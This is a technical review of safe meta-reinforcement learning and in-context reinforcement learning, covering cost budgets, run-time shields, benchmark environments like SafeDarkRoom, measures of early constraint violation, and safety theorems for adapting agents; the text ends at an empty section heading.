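# Constraint violations and shields in meta-reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning

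## Constrained tasks, adapting agents and shields

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and the numbers in the network that training adjusts are its *weights*. Learning usually stops before the agent is deployed.

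Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In-context reinforcement learning is the form of meta-reinforcement learning in which the agent's weights stay fixed on the new task, and the agent learns by conditioning on a growing record of its own interaction.

An agent that is still learning makes mistakes, and outside a simulator some of them cause damage. Researchers have therefore given such agents a cost signal alongside the reward, with a limit on how much cost they may accumulate. Some have also added a *shield*, a component that checks proposed actions at run time and blocks, replaces or reweights those it predicts to be unsafe.

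### A robot in a dark room

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulated task called SafeDarkRoom. In rough outline, a robot moves through a room of 9 × 9 cells, one of which holds a goal and 25 of which hold hazards. The robot perceives only its own position. It gets a reward for reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step onto a hazard.

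The standard formal model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At step t the agent is in state S_t and takes action A_t. It then receives a reward R_{t+1} and a cost C_{t+1}, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. After T steps the episode ends. Write τ for the record of the episode. Then:

- the episode return is G(τ) = R_1 + … + R_T;
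- the episode cost is G_c(τ) = C_1 + … + C_T;
- the safety budget δ is a number that the user sets, and the policy should make the expected return as large as possible subject to E[G_c(τ)] ≤ δ.

The E is an average over the randomness in the policy and the room, so with δ = 5, a policy whose cost is 0 in half of its episodes and 10 in the other half satisfies the constraint.

A *deployment* is a run of K episodes on one test task, during which the goal and hazards stay fixed and the agent keeps its history. Moeini and colleagues maximize total return over the K episodes, subject to the constraint holding in each episode. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the expected cost, averaged over the K episodes, stay within δ. An agent can therefore exceed δ in early episodes if its later costs are low enough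 to compensate. With δ = 5 and K = 10, an agent whose expected cost is 23 in the first episode and 3 in each of the other nine meets the averaged constraint, with a mean of exactly 5, but exceeds the per-episode limit by 18 in the first episode.

The *remaining budget*, B_t = δ − (C_1 + … + C_t), is how much more cost the agent can incur in the current episode without exceeding δ. The *cost-to-go* is the cost still to come before the episode ends. An agent is on course to stay within budget when the cost-to-go is no larger than the remaining budget.

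### Why learning costs something

The robot can find out that a cell is hazardous only by stepping on it. If the 25 hazards were placed uniformly at random, each untried cell would have a probability of about 0.31 of being hazardous, and a robot that stepped on ten untried cells would hit about 3 hazards on average. It could avoid them all by standing still, but then it would never find the goal.

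A better learning algorithm cannot get around this. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that an agent can explore without ever visiting an undesirable state only if it has external knowledge. Training on many earlier rooms provides a kind of external knowledge, because the robot learns where hazards tend to be, but this helps only to the extent that the new room resembles the earlier ones. In a room like this one, a safety budget above zero in effect allows the robot some violations so that it can learn where the hazards are.

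What the robot learns within that allowance stays useful, though, because the hazards do not move during a deployment. If a cell cost 1 in the first episode, the robot can avoid it in the second, so cost may fall over successive episodes. How fast it can fall depends on how the agent uses experience to change its behaviour.

### Adapting by changing the weights

The simplest way is to keep training. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed a method, MAML, that looks for initial weights from which a little further training goes a long way. Let θ be the weights and L_i(θ) the loss on task i, which in reinforcement learning is the expected reward with its sign reversed. Adapting to task i means one gradient step (or a few) with step size α:

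θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

Meta-training then picks the starting weights θ that minimise the sum of L_i(θ_i′) over many tasks. It therefore scores θ by how well the agent does *after* the update.

The agent needs data from the task to compute the gradient. In each training room, the robot walks several trajectories with weights θ, updates to θ_i′, and then walks several more. Only the second batch counts toward the training objective. In a new room, the robot collects a first batch and updates its weights in the same way. Finn and colleagues point out that every further gradient step needs fresh trajectories from the current policy.

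The first batch is the difficult part for safety. The robot collects it with weights that are not adapted to any particular room, and an early collision does not change the policy until the update. Because this kind of policy depends only on the current state, the robot can step on the same hazard several times before then.

### Adapting with fixed weights

The alternative is to give the network a memory. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step it receives the environment's new state, the last action, the last reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. The internal state persists across episodes of the same task and is reset for each new task. Training adjusts the weights slowly, over many tasks, to maximise total reward over all the episodes of a task. After training,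 the weights stay fixed and only the internal state changes as the network adapts to a new task.

That choice of objective affects when the agent explores. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, observes that maximising reward over several episodes creates an implicit need to explore as fast as possible, because whatever the agent learns early raises the reward of every later episode. Duan and colleagues saw this effect in mazes where the agent had to find a target. In small mazes, the mean length of successful runs fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, then rose to between 42 and 44 in episodes three to five (the agent had trained on only two episodes per maze). These figures come from the best of several training runs, and even that agent occasionally forgot where the target was. All of the improvement came between the first and second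 episodes, so if exploring had meant stepping on hazards, one would expect most of the constraint violations in the first episode.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts RL² as an early case of in-context reinforcement learning, although the name came later. It defines the field by agents that solve new tasks with their weights fixed and perform better as information about the task accumulates in the context. The context is whatever record the network takes as input alongside the current state. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes it as evidence about which decision rule is currently right. For the robot, a cost at one cell is evidence against every route through that cell, and a network with the cost in its context can act on it at the next step.

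The usual hypothesis is that the trained network implements some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it computes an action. But Moeini and colleagues report that early agents of this kind did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. One explanation they give is that such a network identifies the training task most like the new one and acts as if it were in that task. A robot doing this in an unfamiliar room would follow a path that was safe in a training room, even if that path is unsafe in the new one.

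### Two ways to train an in-context agent

One way is imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, began by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saving everything it did, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) to predict each action in these learning histories. The loss is the sum over steps of

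−log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

where a_t is the action that the original learner took, o_t its observation, and h_{t−1} the history before it, reaching back over several episodes. The data contain rewards and no costs. Because the learner gets better along the history, the transformer can predict the next action well only if it works out how a slightly improved version of the recent policy would behave. At test time it runs on a history of its own making, and improves.

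One of the tasks was Dark Room, on which the running example is based. It has a 9 × 9 grid, a hidden goal, episodes of 20 steps and no hazards. The transformer learned to find new goals with its weights fixed. A comparison model, trained in the same way but only on expert trajectories, failed to explore and learn in most of the settings tested. This is good evidence that the transformer's ability to learn in context comes from training on records of learning. Near-optimal learning needed a context that spanned two to four episodes.

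The distilled agent also learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated, though the original algorithm reached a slightly higher final return. Laskin and colleagues again got an agent that learned faster than its source when they kept only every tenth episode of the training histories. So the choice of histories partly determines how fast the agent adapts. It presumably affects the agent's mistakes too, since a transformer that imitates a learner which ran into hazards for its first hundred episodes is trained on many examples of those mistakes.

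The other way is to train the policy directly with reinforcement learning, giving it the history as input and maximizing return across many tasks. RL² works like this, and so does SCARED, the budget-aware method of Moeini and colleagues. The network has no algorithm to copy, so it has to discover its own. Imitation usually runs offline on a stored dataset, whereas reinforcement pretraining usually interacts with its training tasks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the training dynamics of the two "entirely different", so a safety result for one need not carry over to the other.

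### What a shield does

A shield sits between the agent's policy and the environment. In the original version for reinforcement learning, Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a safety rule in a formal language and a coarse model of how the environment can respond to actions. The computation has to look ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield must forbid every state from which it would be too late to brake. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or let the agent choose and correct only unsafe choices.

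A *hard shield* removes actions classified as unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simple example of a grid with a slippery floor beside lava. The shield computes the risk of every action in every state and masks those whose risk exceeds a threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001. The threshold in effect determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. Continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, can't be listed and masked one by one. For these, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a projection that modifies the unsafe action instead.

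A *soft shield* leaves every action available but makes the unsafe ones less likely. Suppose the robot has 2 units of budget left, and its policy goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A *cost critic*, a learned function that predicts the future cost of an action, predicts a cost of 5 for going left and 1 for going right. A hard shield would make the robot go right. Kwon and colleagues use a soft rule that multiplies each action's probability by exp(−excess), where the excess is the predicted cost beyond the remaining budget. Going left exceeds the budget by 3, so its probability is divided by about 20, and after rescaling the robot goes left about 7% of the time.

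Why leave it that 7%? Their reason is that the critic is a learned model and can be wrong, and a hard cut-off makes the robot's behaviour sensitive to small errors near the threshold. The price is that a soft shield sometimes lets through an action that it predicts will overspend. (So does the hard version in their work, when every available action is over budget: it falls back on the cheapest.)

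### Permissiveness

A shield that blocks every action is safe but useless, so it also matters how much of the agent's choice a shield leaves open, which is called its *permissiveness*. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely, using the set of policies that pass through a shield unchanged. When the rule is that disaster must never happen, a classical shield can be both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it leaves every safe policy unchanged. But on a slippery floor, nearly every action may carry some tiny risk, and the shield then blocks nearly everything.

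The natural fix is to tolerate a small chance of disaster, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then, in general, be both safe and maximally permissive. Their counterexample can be adapted to the robot. Suppose that a slippery start sends it into a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a short cut that always ends in a hazard and a detour that never does, and the user accepts a 50% chance of hitting a hazard. A policy that takes the short cut on the left and the detour on the right is acceptable, and so is the reverse. But at run time the shield sees only the corridor the robot is in. If it allows both short cuts, a policy that always takes the short cut hits a hazard every time. To be safe, the shield has to block at least one short cut, which means overruling an acceptable policy that uses it.

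The same obstacle applies to any shield that has to keep expected cost within a budget, because the probability of disaster is a special case of expected cost (the first hazard has a cost of 1 and later hazards have a cost of 0).

### Shields and trained constraints

Another approach is to build the safety budget into training, for instance by subtracting a penalty from the objective whenever the agent exceeds it. The constraint then shapes the policy, but after training nothing compares individual actions with the budget, whereas a shield does so at every step. Kwon and colleagues criticize earlier safe in-context agents on these grounds, arguing that a policy with frozen weights may still give some probability to actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

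However, a shield can use only the information it has. The one that Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* requires a map of which transitions are possible, though not of how probable they are. No such map exists for the dark room, so a shield there has to learn about the hazards from past rooms and from the same collisions as the robot. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a shield that learns as it goes faces its own trade-off between safety and exploration. In the dark room, a shield that blocks every untried cell keeps the robot from ever reaching the goal, while one that allows them cannot prevent the first collision.

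It is also hard to tell in advance whether a shield will slow learning. Carr and colleagues describe an environment where one region leads to the goal, one is a dead end and one risks disaster. An agent that initially chooses at random enters the region that leads to the goal in a third of its episodes, and a shield that blocks the other two saves it from exploring them. They also warn that an overly conservative shield can restrict performance.

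Two questions therefore need experiments as well as proofs. The first is whether an adapting agent exceeds its safety budget mainly in the initial, exploratory episodes of a deployment or also in later ones. The second is how a shield affects the agent's *adaptation curve* (its return or cost plotted against the episode number), its freedom of action, and the return it finally reaches.

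## Test environments and measures of early violation

An agent has to learn the hidden parts of a task in its first episodes, so the timing of violations depends partly on the test environment. Moeini and colleagues built three families of environments for in-context agents, called SafeDarkRoom, SafeDarkMujoco and SafeVelocity. The shielding study by Kwon and colleagues later reused them, as did *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers on stored learning histories that include costs. Moeini, Kwon, Feng and Zhang co-wrote all three papers, so none of the results comes from a group independent of the benchmarks' designers.

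### Three families of tasks

SafeDarkRoom is the room from the running example. The robot starts in the centre. In Moeini and colleagues' version, the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 30 steps. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the return is either 0 or 1.

This ending rule also affects the cost. If the 25 hazards were scattered evenly over the 81 cells, a robot that ignored them would incur a cost of about 9 if it wandered for all 30 steps, but about 2 if it took a six-step path to the goal. So cost can fall from one episode to the next because the robot has learned where the goal is, even if it has learned nothing about the hazards.

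SafeDarkMujoco moves the same problem into continuous space, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robot is either Point or Car, two standard bodies from an existing safety benchmark, and the distillation study calls the corresponding tasks PointGoal and CarGoal. The robot senses its own motion, position and rotation but has no lidar or other range sensing, so it discovers hazards by hitting them and the goal by reaching it. A collision is probably harder to learn from here than on the grid, because the robot rarely returns to exactly the same point and has to work out from one contact which nearby positions are also dangerous.

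In SafeVelocity, the agent controls either HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, or Ant, a four-legged one, and incurs a cost when it runs faster than a limit it cannot observe. Each task multiplies the default limit by a different factor, and there is no goal to search for. A single step that incurs a cost is more informative here than in the dark room, because it rules out every higher speed too, rather than just one cell.

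### From the centre to the edge

Earlier Dark Room experiments placed goals at random and held out some positions for testing. Moeini and colleagues object that an agent can pass such a test by interpolation. For example, if the training goals sit on the black squares of a chessboard, the agent can reach a white square by combining what it learned about the surrounding black squares.

They therefore draw the training and test layouts from opposite distributions. For a position x at distance d(x, c) from the centre c,

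P_train(x) ∝ exp(−α d(x, c))

P_test(x) ∝ exp(+α d(x, c))

where α > 0 sets how strong the shift is. The same rule places goals and obstacles. Since the robot starts at c, training tends to surround it with hazards and put the goal close by. At test the goal is usually far away, and most of the hazards lie out near the edge with it.

With α = 0.5, the value that Moeini and colleagues use, the centre of the 9 × 9 grid is about 17 times as likely as a corner in training, and at test this ratio is reversed. A single position drawn from the formula, such as the goal's, is on the outermost ring of cells with probability 0.18 in training and 0.62 at test, so a trained agent has seen goals at the edge, but not often.

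Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as α grows without limit. They measure separation by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. But at α = 0.5 the distance for a single draw works out at only about 0.49. Their proof also squares d(x, c), while their main text does not, and the difference is large: with squared distances the same α would give about 0.999. Both later studies state the formula without the square. If that is the version in the code, "out-of-distribution" here means that the test positions are uncommon in training, and not that they are absent from it. (A whole map of 25 obstacles differs more between training and test than a single draw does.)

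Early violations depend on the direction of the shift. A robot that stays near its starting point at test time meets few hazards, so it can stay within budget in the first episode by barely exploring. Its cost rises when it heads for the edge, which may happen in the first episode or much later. A low first-episode cost is therefore a good sign only if the return is also rising.

Held-out speeds are an easier test of generalisation than the edge-oriented layouts. Moeini and colleagues use speed multipliers from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05 and keep some of them for testing. An agent tested at 0.75 may well have trained at 0.70 and 0.80, so it could interpolate between them, which the edge-oriented layouts are meant to prevent. The agent also has to find only one unknown number, rather than the positions of a goal and 25 obstacles.

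However, a task that is easier to generalise to may be no easier to do safely. Budgets in SafeVelocity start at 0, and an agent with a budget of 0 violates the constraint if it finds the limit by exceeding it.

### Which scores can be compared

The three studies use the same environment families with different settings. Cells with three values list them in the order SafeDarkRoom, SafeDarkMujoco, SafeVelocity.

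| Setting | Moeini and colleagues, SCARED | Kwon and colleagues, distillation | Kwon and colleagues, shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid size | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 | – |
| Obstacles on the grid | 25 | 50 | – |
| Test budgets | 1–10, 10–50, 0–5 | 1–15, 10–50, 0–15 | 1–15, 10–50, 0–5 |
| Speed limit, as a multiple of the default | 0.5–1.0 | 0.5–2.0 | 0.5–2.0 |
| Episodes per deployment | 50, 20, 20 | 50, 20, 10 | – |
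| Maximum steps per episode | 30, 75, 75 | 30, 75, 200 | – |

(The episode counts for SCARED are pretraining settings.)

Costs and returns on the grid are not comparable between the SCARED and distillation studies because the grids differ in size. Obstacle density is about the same, at 31% and 30%, but the edge is six cells from the start on the larger grid and four on the smaller one.

The episodes also seem to end differently. The distillation study collected 19,776 grid histories of 50 episodes each, totaling 29.7 million steps, or 30 per episode, so its episodes apparently continue after the robot reaches the goal. One of its models has a mean final return of 1.087, which would be impossible under the SCARED rule of a single reward of 1.

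The problem is worse in SafeVelocity. An agent has more time to collect both reward and cost in a 200-step episode than in a 75-step one, and the range of speed limits differs. Total return over a deployment also depends on the number of episodes, so a total over 20 episodes is hard to compare with one over 10.

The navigation tasks come closest to a common test, because all three studies use the same budget range and the first two also use the same number and length of episodes. However, the distillation study places goals and hazards with α = 0.2, while the SCARED study uses α = 0.5. If the arenas are the same size, the distillation study's shift is milder.

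None of this affects comparisons within a study, where the methods face the same kinds of task. But when Kwon and colleagues plot their distilled agent beside the older version from the SCARED study, they warn that the two evaluations used different test tasks and that the comparison cannot show what caused the gap.

### Four meanings of staying within budget

A claim that an agent adapts safely can refer to any of four requirements.

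- **Expected cost within budget in every episode.** E[G_c(τ_k)] ≤ δ for every k, as in the SCARED study and also the distillation study.
- **Average cost within budget over K episodes.** (1/K) Σ_k E[G_c(τ_k)] ≤ δ, as in the shielding study.
- **Every intermediate policy feasible.** At each stage of adaptation, the policy that the agent has reached would keep expected cost within δ if the agent ran it for an episode. Moeini and colleagues credit SafeMeta, a method that adapts by updating its weights, with a guarantee of "anytime safety", which is a requirement of this kind.
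- **No unsafe state ever visited.** The probability that the agent enters an unsafe state, at any step of any episode, is zero.

An agent can satisfy the requirement on each episode without satisfying the requirement on each intermediate policy. Suppose that the cost budget δ is 5 and that the first episode goes well half the time. After a good first episode the agent's policy has an expected cost of 2, and after a bad one it has an expected cost of 8. At the start of deployment, the expected cost of the second episode is therefore 5, which meets the constraint, even though half the time the agent enters that episode with a policy that exceeds the budget. Averaging over histories hides this violation, which a user who has just watched a bad first episode would presumably want to know about.

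The requirements can be ordered by strictness. If an agent never enters an unsafe state, and only unsafe states incur cost, every policy it runs has zero cost and is feasible. If every policy it runs is feasible, the expected cost of each episode is within budget, and so is the average across episodes. When δ is positive, none of these implications holds in reverse.

When δ = 0, all four are equivalent, provided that costs are never negative and every unsafe state has a positive cost. An expected cost of zero then means that, with probability one, the agent incurs no cost. This is why a budget near zero is much harder to meet than a slightly larger one.

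### Violation rate and excess cost

In the distillation study, Kwon and colleagues summarise the recorded costs with two measures. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. The excess cost is the mean of max(0, G_c − δ), so every episode within budget counts as zero.

Suppose δ = 5 and a deployment lasts ten episodes, with a cost of 20 in the first, 5 in the second and 3 in each of the other eight. For simplicity, these costs are certain, so they equal the expected costs.

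The total cost over the ten episodes is 49, an average of 4.9, so the average requirement holds. But the first episode exceeds the limit by 15, which breaks the per-episode requirement, and the agent's initial policy is infeasible. If every unit of cost means contact with something unsafe, the agent also breaks the strictest requirement in all ten episodes.

The violation rate is 10%, because only the first episode exceeds the limit (the second reaches exactly 5, which is allowed). The excess cost is 15/10 = 1.5, all from the first episode.

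The two measures are linked by an identity:

E[max(0, G_c − δ)] = Pr(G_c > δ) · E[G_c − δ | G_c > δ]

Excess cost equals the violation rate times the mean overshoot of the episodes that exceed the budget. Here that is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. An agent that exceeded the budget by 3 in half of its episodes would have the same excess cost but five times the violation rate. Kwon and colleagues found a similar case on Ant, where two agents each had an excess cost of about 2.2, but one violated the budget about half as often as the other. Which agent is safer depends on whether one large overrun is worse than several small ones, which can't be determined from either number.

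Expected cost can be within budget even when the violation rate is above zero. The earlier policy that incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal frequency meets its budget of 5 in expectation but has a violation rate of 50% and an expected excess cost of 2.5. If the expected excess cost is zero, however, the expected cost must be within budget, because max(0, G_c − δ) is never smaller than G_c − δ.

Both measures also depend on how large the budgets are. On the 13 × 13 grid, a robot that wandered for 30 steps over evenly scattered hazards would incur a cost of about 9. Budgets there are uniform between 1 and 15, so more than 40% of deployments have a larger budget than that. Those deployments hardly test the agent's caution, and they lower the violation rate. The test hazards are not evenly scattered, so this estimate is rough, but it is a good reason not to compare violation rates across different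 budget ranges.

The more common measure, mean cost, has a worse problem because it pools deployments with different budgets. Its curve over episodes can stay well below the average budget while deployments with small budgets exceed theirs. Kwon and colleagues criticise the earlier safe in-context studies for relying on mean cost.

That criticism is slightly too broad. When Moeini and colleagues vary the budget, they plot it against the maximum episode cost in the deployment, which would be 20 in the worked example and would reveal the overrun. Kwon and colleagues plot the average episode cost in the same kind of experiment. The average fits the constraint they adopt, but in the worked example it would be 4.9 against a budget of 5, so the plot would not reveal the overrun.

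### Measuring whether violations come early

If the episode that cost 20 came last instead of first, the average cost, maximum cost, violation rate and excess cost would all stay the same, even though the agent would be failing after nine episodes of experience rather than at the start. A measure of early violation therefore has to use the order of the episodes.

A simple one is the share of all excess cost that falls in the first m episodes. Let e_k be the excess cost in episode k, averaged over deployments. Then

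F(m) = (e_1 + … + e_m) / (e_1 + … + e_K)

If the excess were spread evenly, F(m) would equal m/K, so a value well above m/K means the excess is concentrated early. In the worked example, F(1) = 1, while m/K = 0.1. Moving the high-cost episode to the end gives F(1) = 0. Replacing excess costs with violation rates in the same ratio gives the early share of violations.

The measure needs some care:

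- Many deployments have no excess at all, which makes their individual shares undefined. It is better to add up the excess over deployments before dividing.
- The choice of m should come before the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick the value that makes the concentration look strongest.
- F(m) depends on K unless violations eventually stop. Suppose that the excess is 15 in the first episode and 0.5 in every later one. Then F(1) is about 0.77 over 10 episodes and about 0.38 over 50, although the agent's behaviour is the same. Since deployments on these benchmarks have between 10 and 50 episodes, a fair comparison would cut them all to the same length.
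- A share says nothing about size, so it belongs beside the excess cost itself.

For agents that adapt by changing their weights, the measure also depends on which episodes are counted. Leaving out the batch that a MAML agent collects before its first update would remove the episodes in which one would expect the most violations, and that batch can be large. Moeini and colleagues list a batch size of 1,500 for their weight-updating baselines outside the grid. If that number counts steps, as is usual, one update uses as much experience as 20 full episodes of 75 steps, which is an in-context agent's entire deployment. The first point on the weight-updating agent's adaptation curve would then cover far more exposure to hazards than the first point on the in-context agent's curve.

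None of the three in-context studies reports F(m) or an equivalent. The distillation study comes closest because it plots the violation rate and excess cost for each episode, so anyone with the underlying numbers could compute the share. The other two plot the mean cost for each episode, which isn't enough to recover the excess because budgets differ between deployments.

Even without those numbers, the overall violation rate limits the share of violations that can occur early. If the violation rate is v, a deployment of K episodes contains K·v violating episodes on average, and at most m of them can be in the first m episodes. The early share is therefore at most m/(K·v). One agent in the distillation study had a violation rate of 0.180 on the grid, where K = 50, so it had about nine violating episodes per deployment. The first episode can account for at most 11% of these, and the first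 four for less than half.

Most of that agent's violations therefore came after the fourth episode. They could still be concentrated early in the weaker sense, because 11% in the first episode would be well above the 2% expected from an even spread. Excess cost has no such limit, since a single early episode can overshoot by a lot. An agent could therefore have most of its violations late and most of its excess cost early.

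## What is proved about safety during adaptation

A proof can cover the first episodes of a deployment without anyone counting violations. Several groups have proved safety theorems for adapting agents. Some cover only the agent's final policy, and others cover every policy it runs while adapting. The theorems also differ in how much the agent needs to know beforehand.

Most of them discount future costs, multiplying a cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. In this section, the safety budget δ limits the discounted total.

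### Violations averaged over tasks

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, claim the first provable guarantees for constrained meta-reinforcement learning. Their agent trains on N tasks in sequence, for M iterations each, using an existing algorithm called CRPO. At each iteration, CRPO updates the policy to raise the reward if the current policy is within the cost limit, and to lower the cost if it isn't.

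For a single task t, the policy π̂_t that CRPO returns satisfies

E[J_c(π̂_t)] − δ_t ≤ 2D_t/(αM) + 4αc²|S||A|/(1 − γ)³

where J_c is the expected discounted cost, α the learning rate, c the largest possible reward or cost in one step, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. D_t measures how far the optimal policy is from the policy that CRPO started with. (It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits.) The same expression bounds the shortfall in return. A better starting policy therefore improves both, and the job of the meta-learner is to find one:

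1. Run CRPO on task t from the current starting policy to get π̂_t.
2. Estimate from the recorded trajectories how often π̂_t visits each state.
3. Move the starting policy a little towards π̂_t, giving more weight to states that π̂_t visits often, and adjust the learning rate by a similar gradient step.
4. Go on to task t + 1.

Step 3 uses π̂_t because the agent never sees the optimal policy. The main theorem includes the resulting error. Averaged over the N tasks, both the violation and the shortfall in return are at most of order

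(1/√M) · √(1/√N + E/N + D̂²)

Here E is the sum of the errors from using π̂_t and estimated visits. D̂² is the mean divergence between the returned policies and the best single starting policy for all of them, so it is small when the tasks are similar. The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but if the tasks are dissimilar, a term of order D̂/√M remains no matter how many tasks the agent has seen.

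The constants are large. For the dark room, with 81 cells, five actions, γ = 0.9 and the best choice of α, the single-task bound is about 3,600·√(D_t/M). CRPO needs about 130,000 iterations if D_t = 1, or about 1,300 if D_t = 0.01, before the bound falls below 10, a cost that no policy can exceed. A good starting policy therefore helps a lot, but the bound is far too loose to certify a budget of 5 over a few dozen episodes.

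The theorem also does not rule out violations early in a task, because the average it bounds counts only π̂_t, the policy at the end of each task. The average is signed, so a cost of 5 below budget on one task cancels an overrun of 5 on another. The theorem requires the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state, since otherwise D_t could be infinite. A robot would therefore start with some chance of stepping onto an adjacent cell even if that cell were hazardous in every room.

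The method needs no safe starting policy or simulator, and the tasks need not come from a fixed distribution. Khattar and colleagues extend the theorem to environments that change over time, where the bound depends on how far the ideal starting policy moves from task to task.

Khattar and colleagues tested their method on Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes in it, on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and on two simulated robots. The alternatives included starting from a random policy, from an average of earlier policies, and from the policy learned on one earlier task. Over ten runs on dissimilar Frozen Lake tasks, their method reached higher rewards and lower violations sooner than the alternatives. On Acrobot it reduced violations to zero, while the policy from a single earlier task earned high rewards but failed to satisfy both constraints. Averaging earlier policies did poorly even when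 the tasks were similar. The comparisons measure how fast violations fall during training on a task, so they presuppose that some occur early on. Khattar and colleagues leave zero violation to future work.

### Keeping every updated policy within budget

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) also aim to guarantee the safety of intermediate policies during adaptation. Their method, SafeMeta, starts from a policy that satisfies the safety constraints on every task in a known family, then allows only updates that keep the constraints satisfied.

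Unlike MAML, SafeMeta constrains the policy that collects the first batch of data. Meta-training maximises the expected return after one adaptation step, subject to

J_c(π₀) ≤ δ + s on every task in the family

where π₀ is the starting policy and s ≥ 0 is some slack that the designer may allow. On a new task, the agent then adapts as follows:

1. For each action a in each state x, work out the reward advantage A(x, a) and the cost advantage A_c(x, a). These are how much more reward and cost the action brings than the current policy's average from that state.
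2. Solve for a multiplier u ≥ 0 that sets how heavily cost counts against reward.
3. Replace the policy π by π_new(a|x) ∝ π(a|x) · exp([A(x, a) − u·A_c(x, a)]/η), where a larger η means a smaller change.
4. Repeat from the new policy.

If u = 1 and η = 2, an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 3 has its probability multiplied by exp(−1), or about 0.37, before rescaling. This reweighting resembles the soft shield of Kwon and colleagues, but SafeMeta reweights the policy once per update, while a shield does so at every step. Because step 3 is a formula, the agent doesn't need to run an inner optimisation over the weights. The abstract of *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives savings of up to 70% in training time and 50% in testing time.

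The safety argument is by induction. If the current policy is within budget and η is large enough, the update has a solution, the new policy is also within budget, and its return is no lower. The new policy then satisfies the condition for the next update, and so on. Xu and Zhu call this anytime safety.

However, the accompanying theorem on return shows what strict safety costs. Let

B = 4γκA_max R/(1 − γ)²

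where A_max is the largest cost advantage, κ is a constant, and R measures how widely the tasks in the family differ (judging by the notation, it is a radius). The designer picks a reserve b between 0 and B and sets the slack to s = B − b. After one update, the cost exceeds the budget by at most B − b on any task in the family. The expected return comes close to that of the best policy that spends at most δ − b, up to a term that grows with the variation among tasks.

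With δ = 5 and B = 2, for example, the designer can choose b = 2. The agent then stays within the budget in expectation, but the theorem compares its return only with the returns of policies that meet a budget of 3. With b = 0, the comparison is with the best policy that meets the full budget of 5, but the agent may exceed that budget by 2 in expectation. At γ = 0.99, the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is about 39,600, so unless the other constants are tiny, the tasks must be very similar for B to be small compared with any sensible budget.

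With zero slack, the theorem guarantees that every policy, including the first, has an expected cost within δ, though single episodes can still exceed δ by chance. But Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that this guarantee assumes the test task is known. The update formula uses the true cost advantages in the new task, which a robot in a dark room doesn't have. Its first batch of episodes is safe because the starting policy is safe in every room of the family. The guarantee no longer applies from the first update, when the robot has to estimate the cost of actions from the few hazards it has happened to step on.

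Ni and Kamgarpour make a similar objection to Meta-CPO, an earlier method from Cho and Sun's *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2024). Meta-CPO guarantees that the adapted policy meets the constraints, but not that the agent is safe while it explores.

Xu and Zhu compared SafeMeta with Meta-CPO, a multi-task version of CRPO, and MAML with a cost penalty. They used three locomotion tasks (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three collision-avoidance tasks (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). They report that SafeMeta achieved better returns and strict compliance with the constraints. For Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle, they plot the largest cost over all test tasks against the number of adaptation steps, up to about 15. The largest cost is the right measure for a theorem about every task in a family, and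 it is a much harder test than the mean. However, each point on the curve is an update, so the plot doesn't show how cost varied among the episodes behind each point. Moeini and colleagues later used SafeMeta as a baseline on their own benchmarks.

### Starting safe on an unknown task

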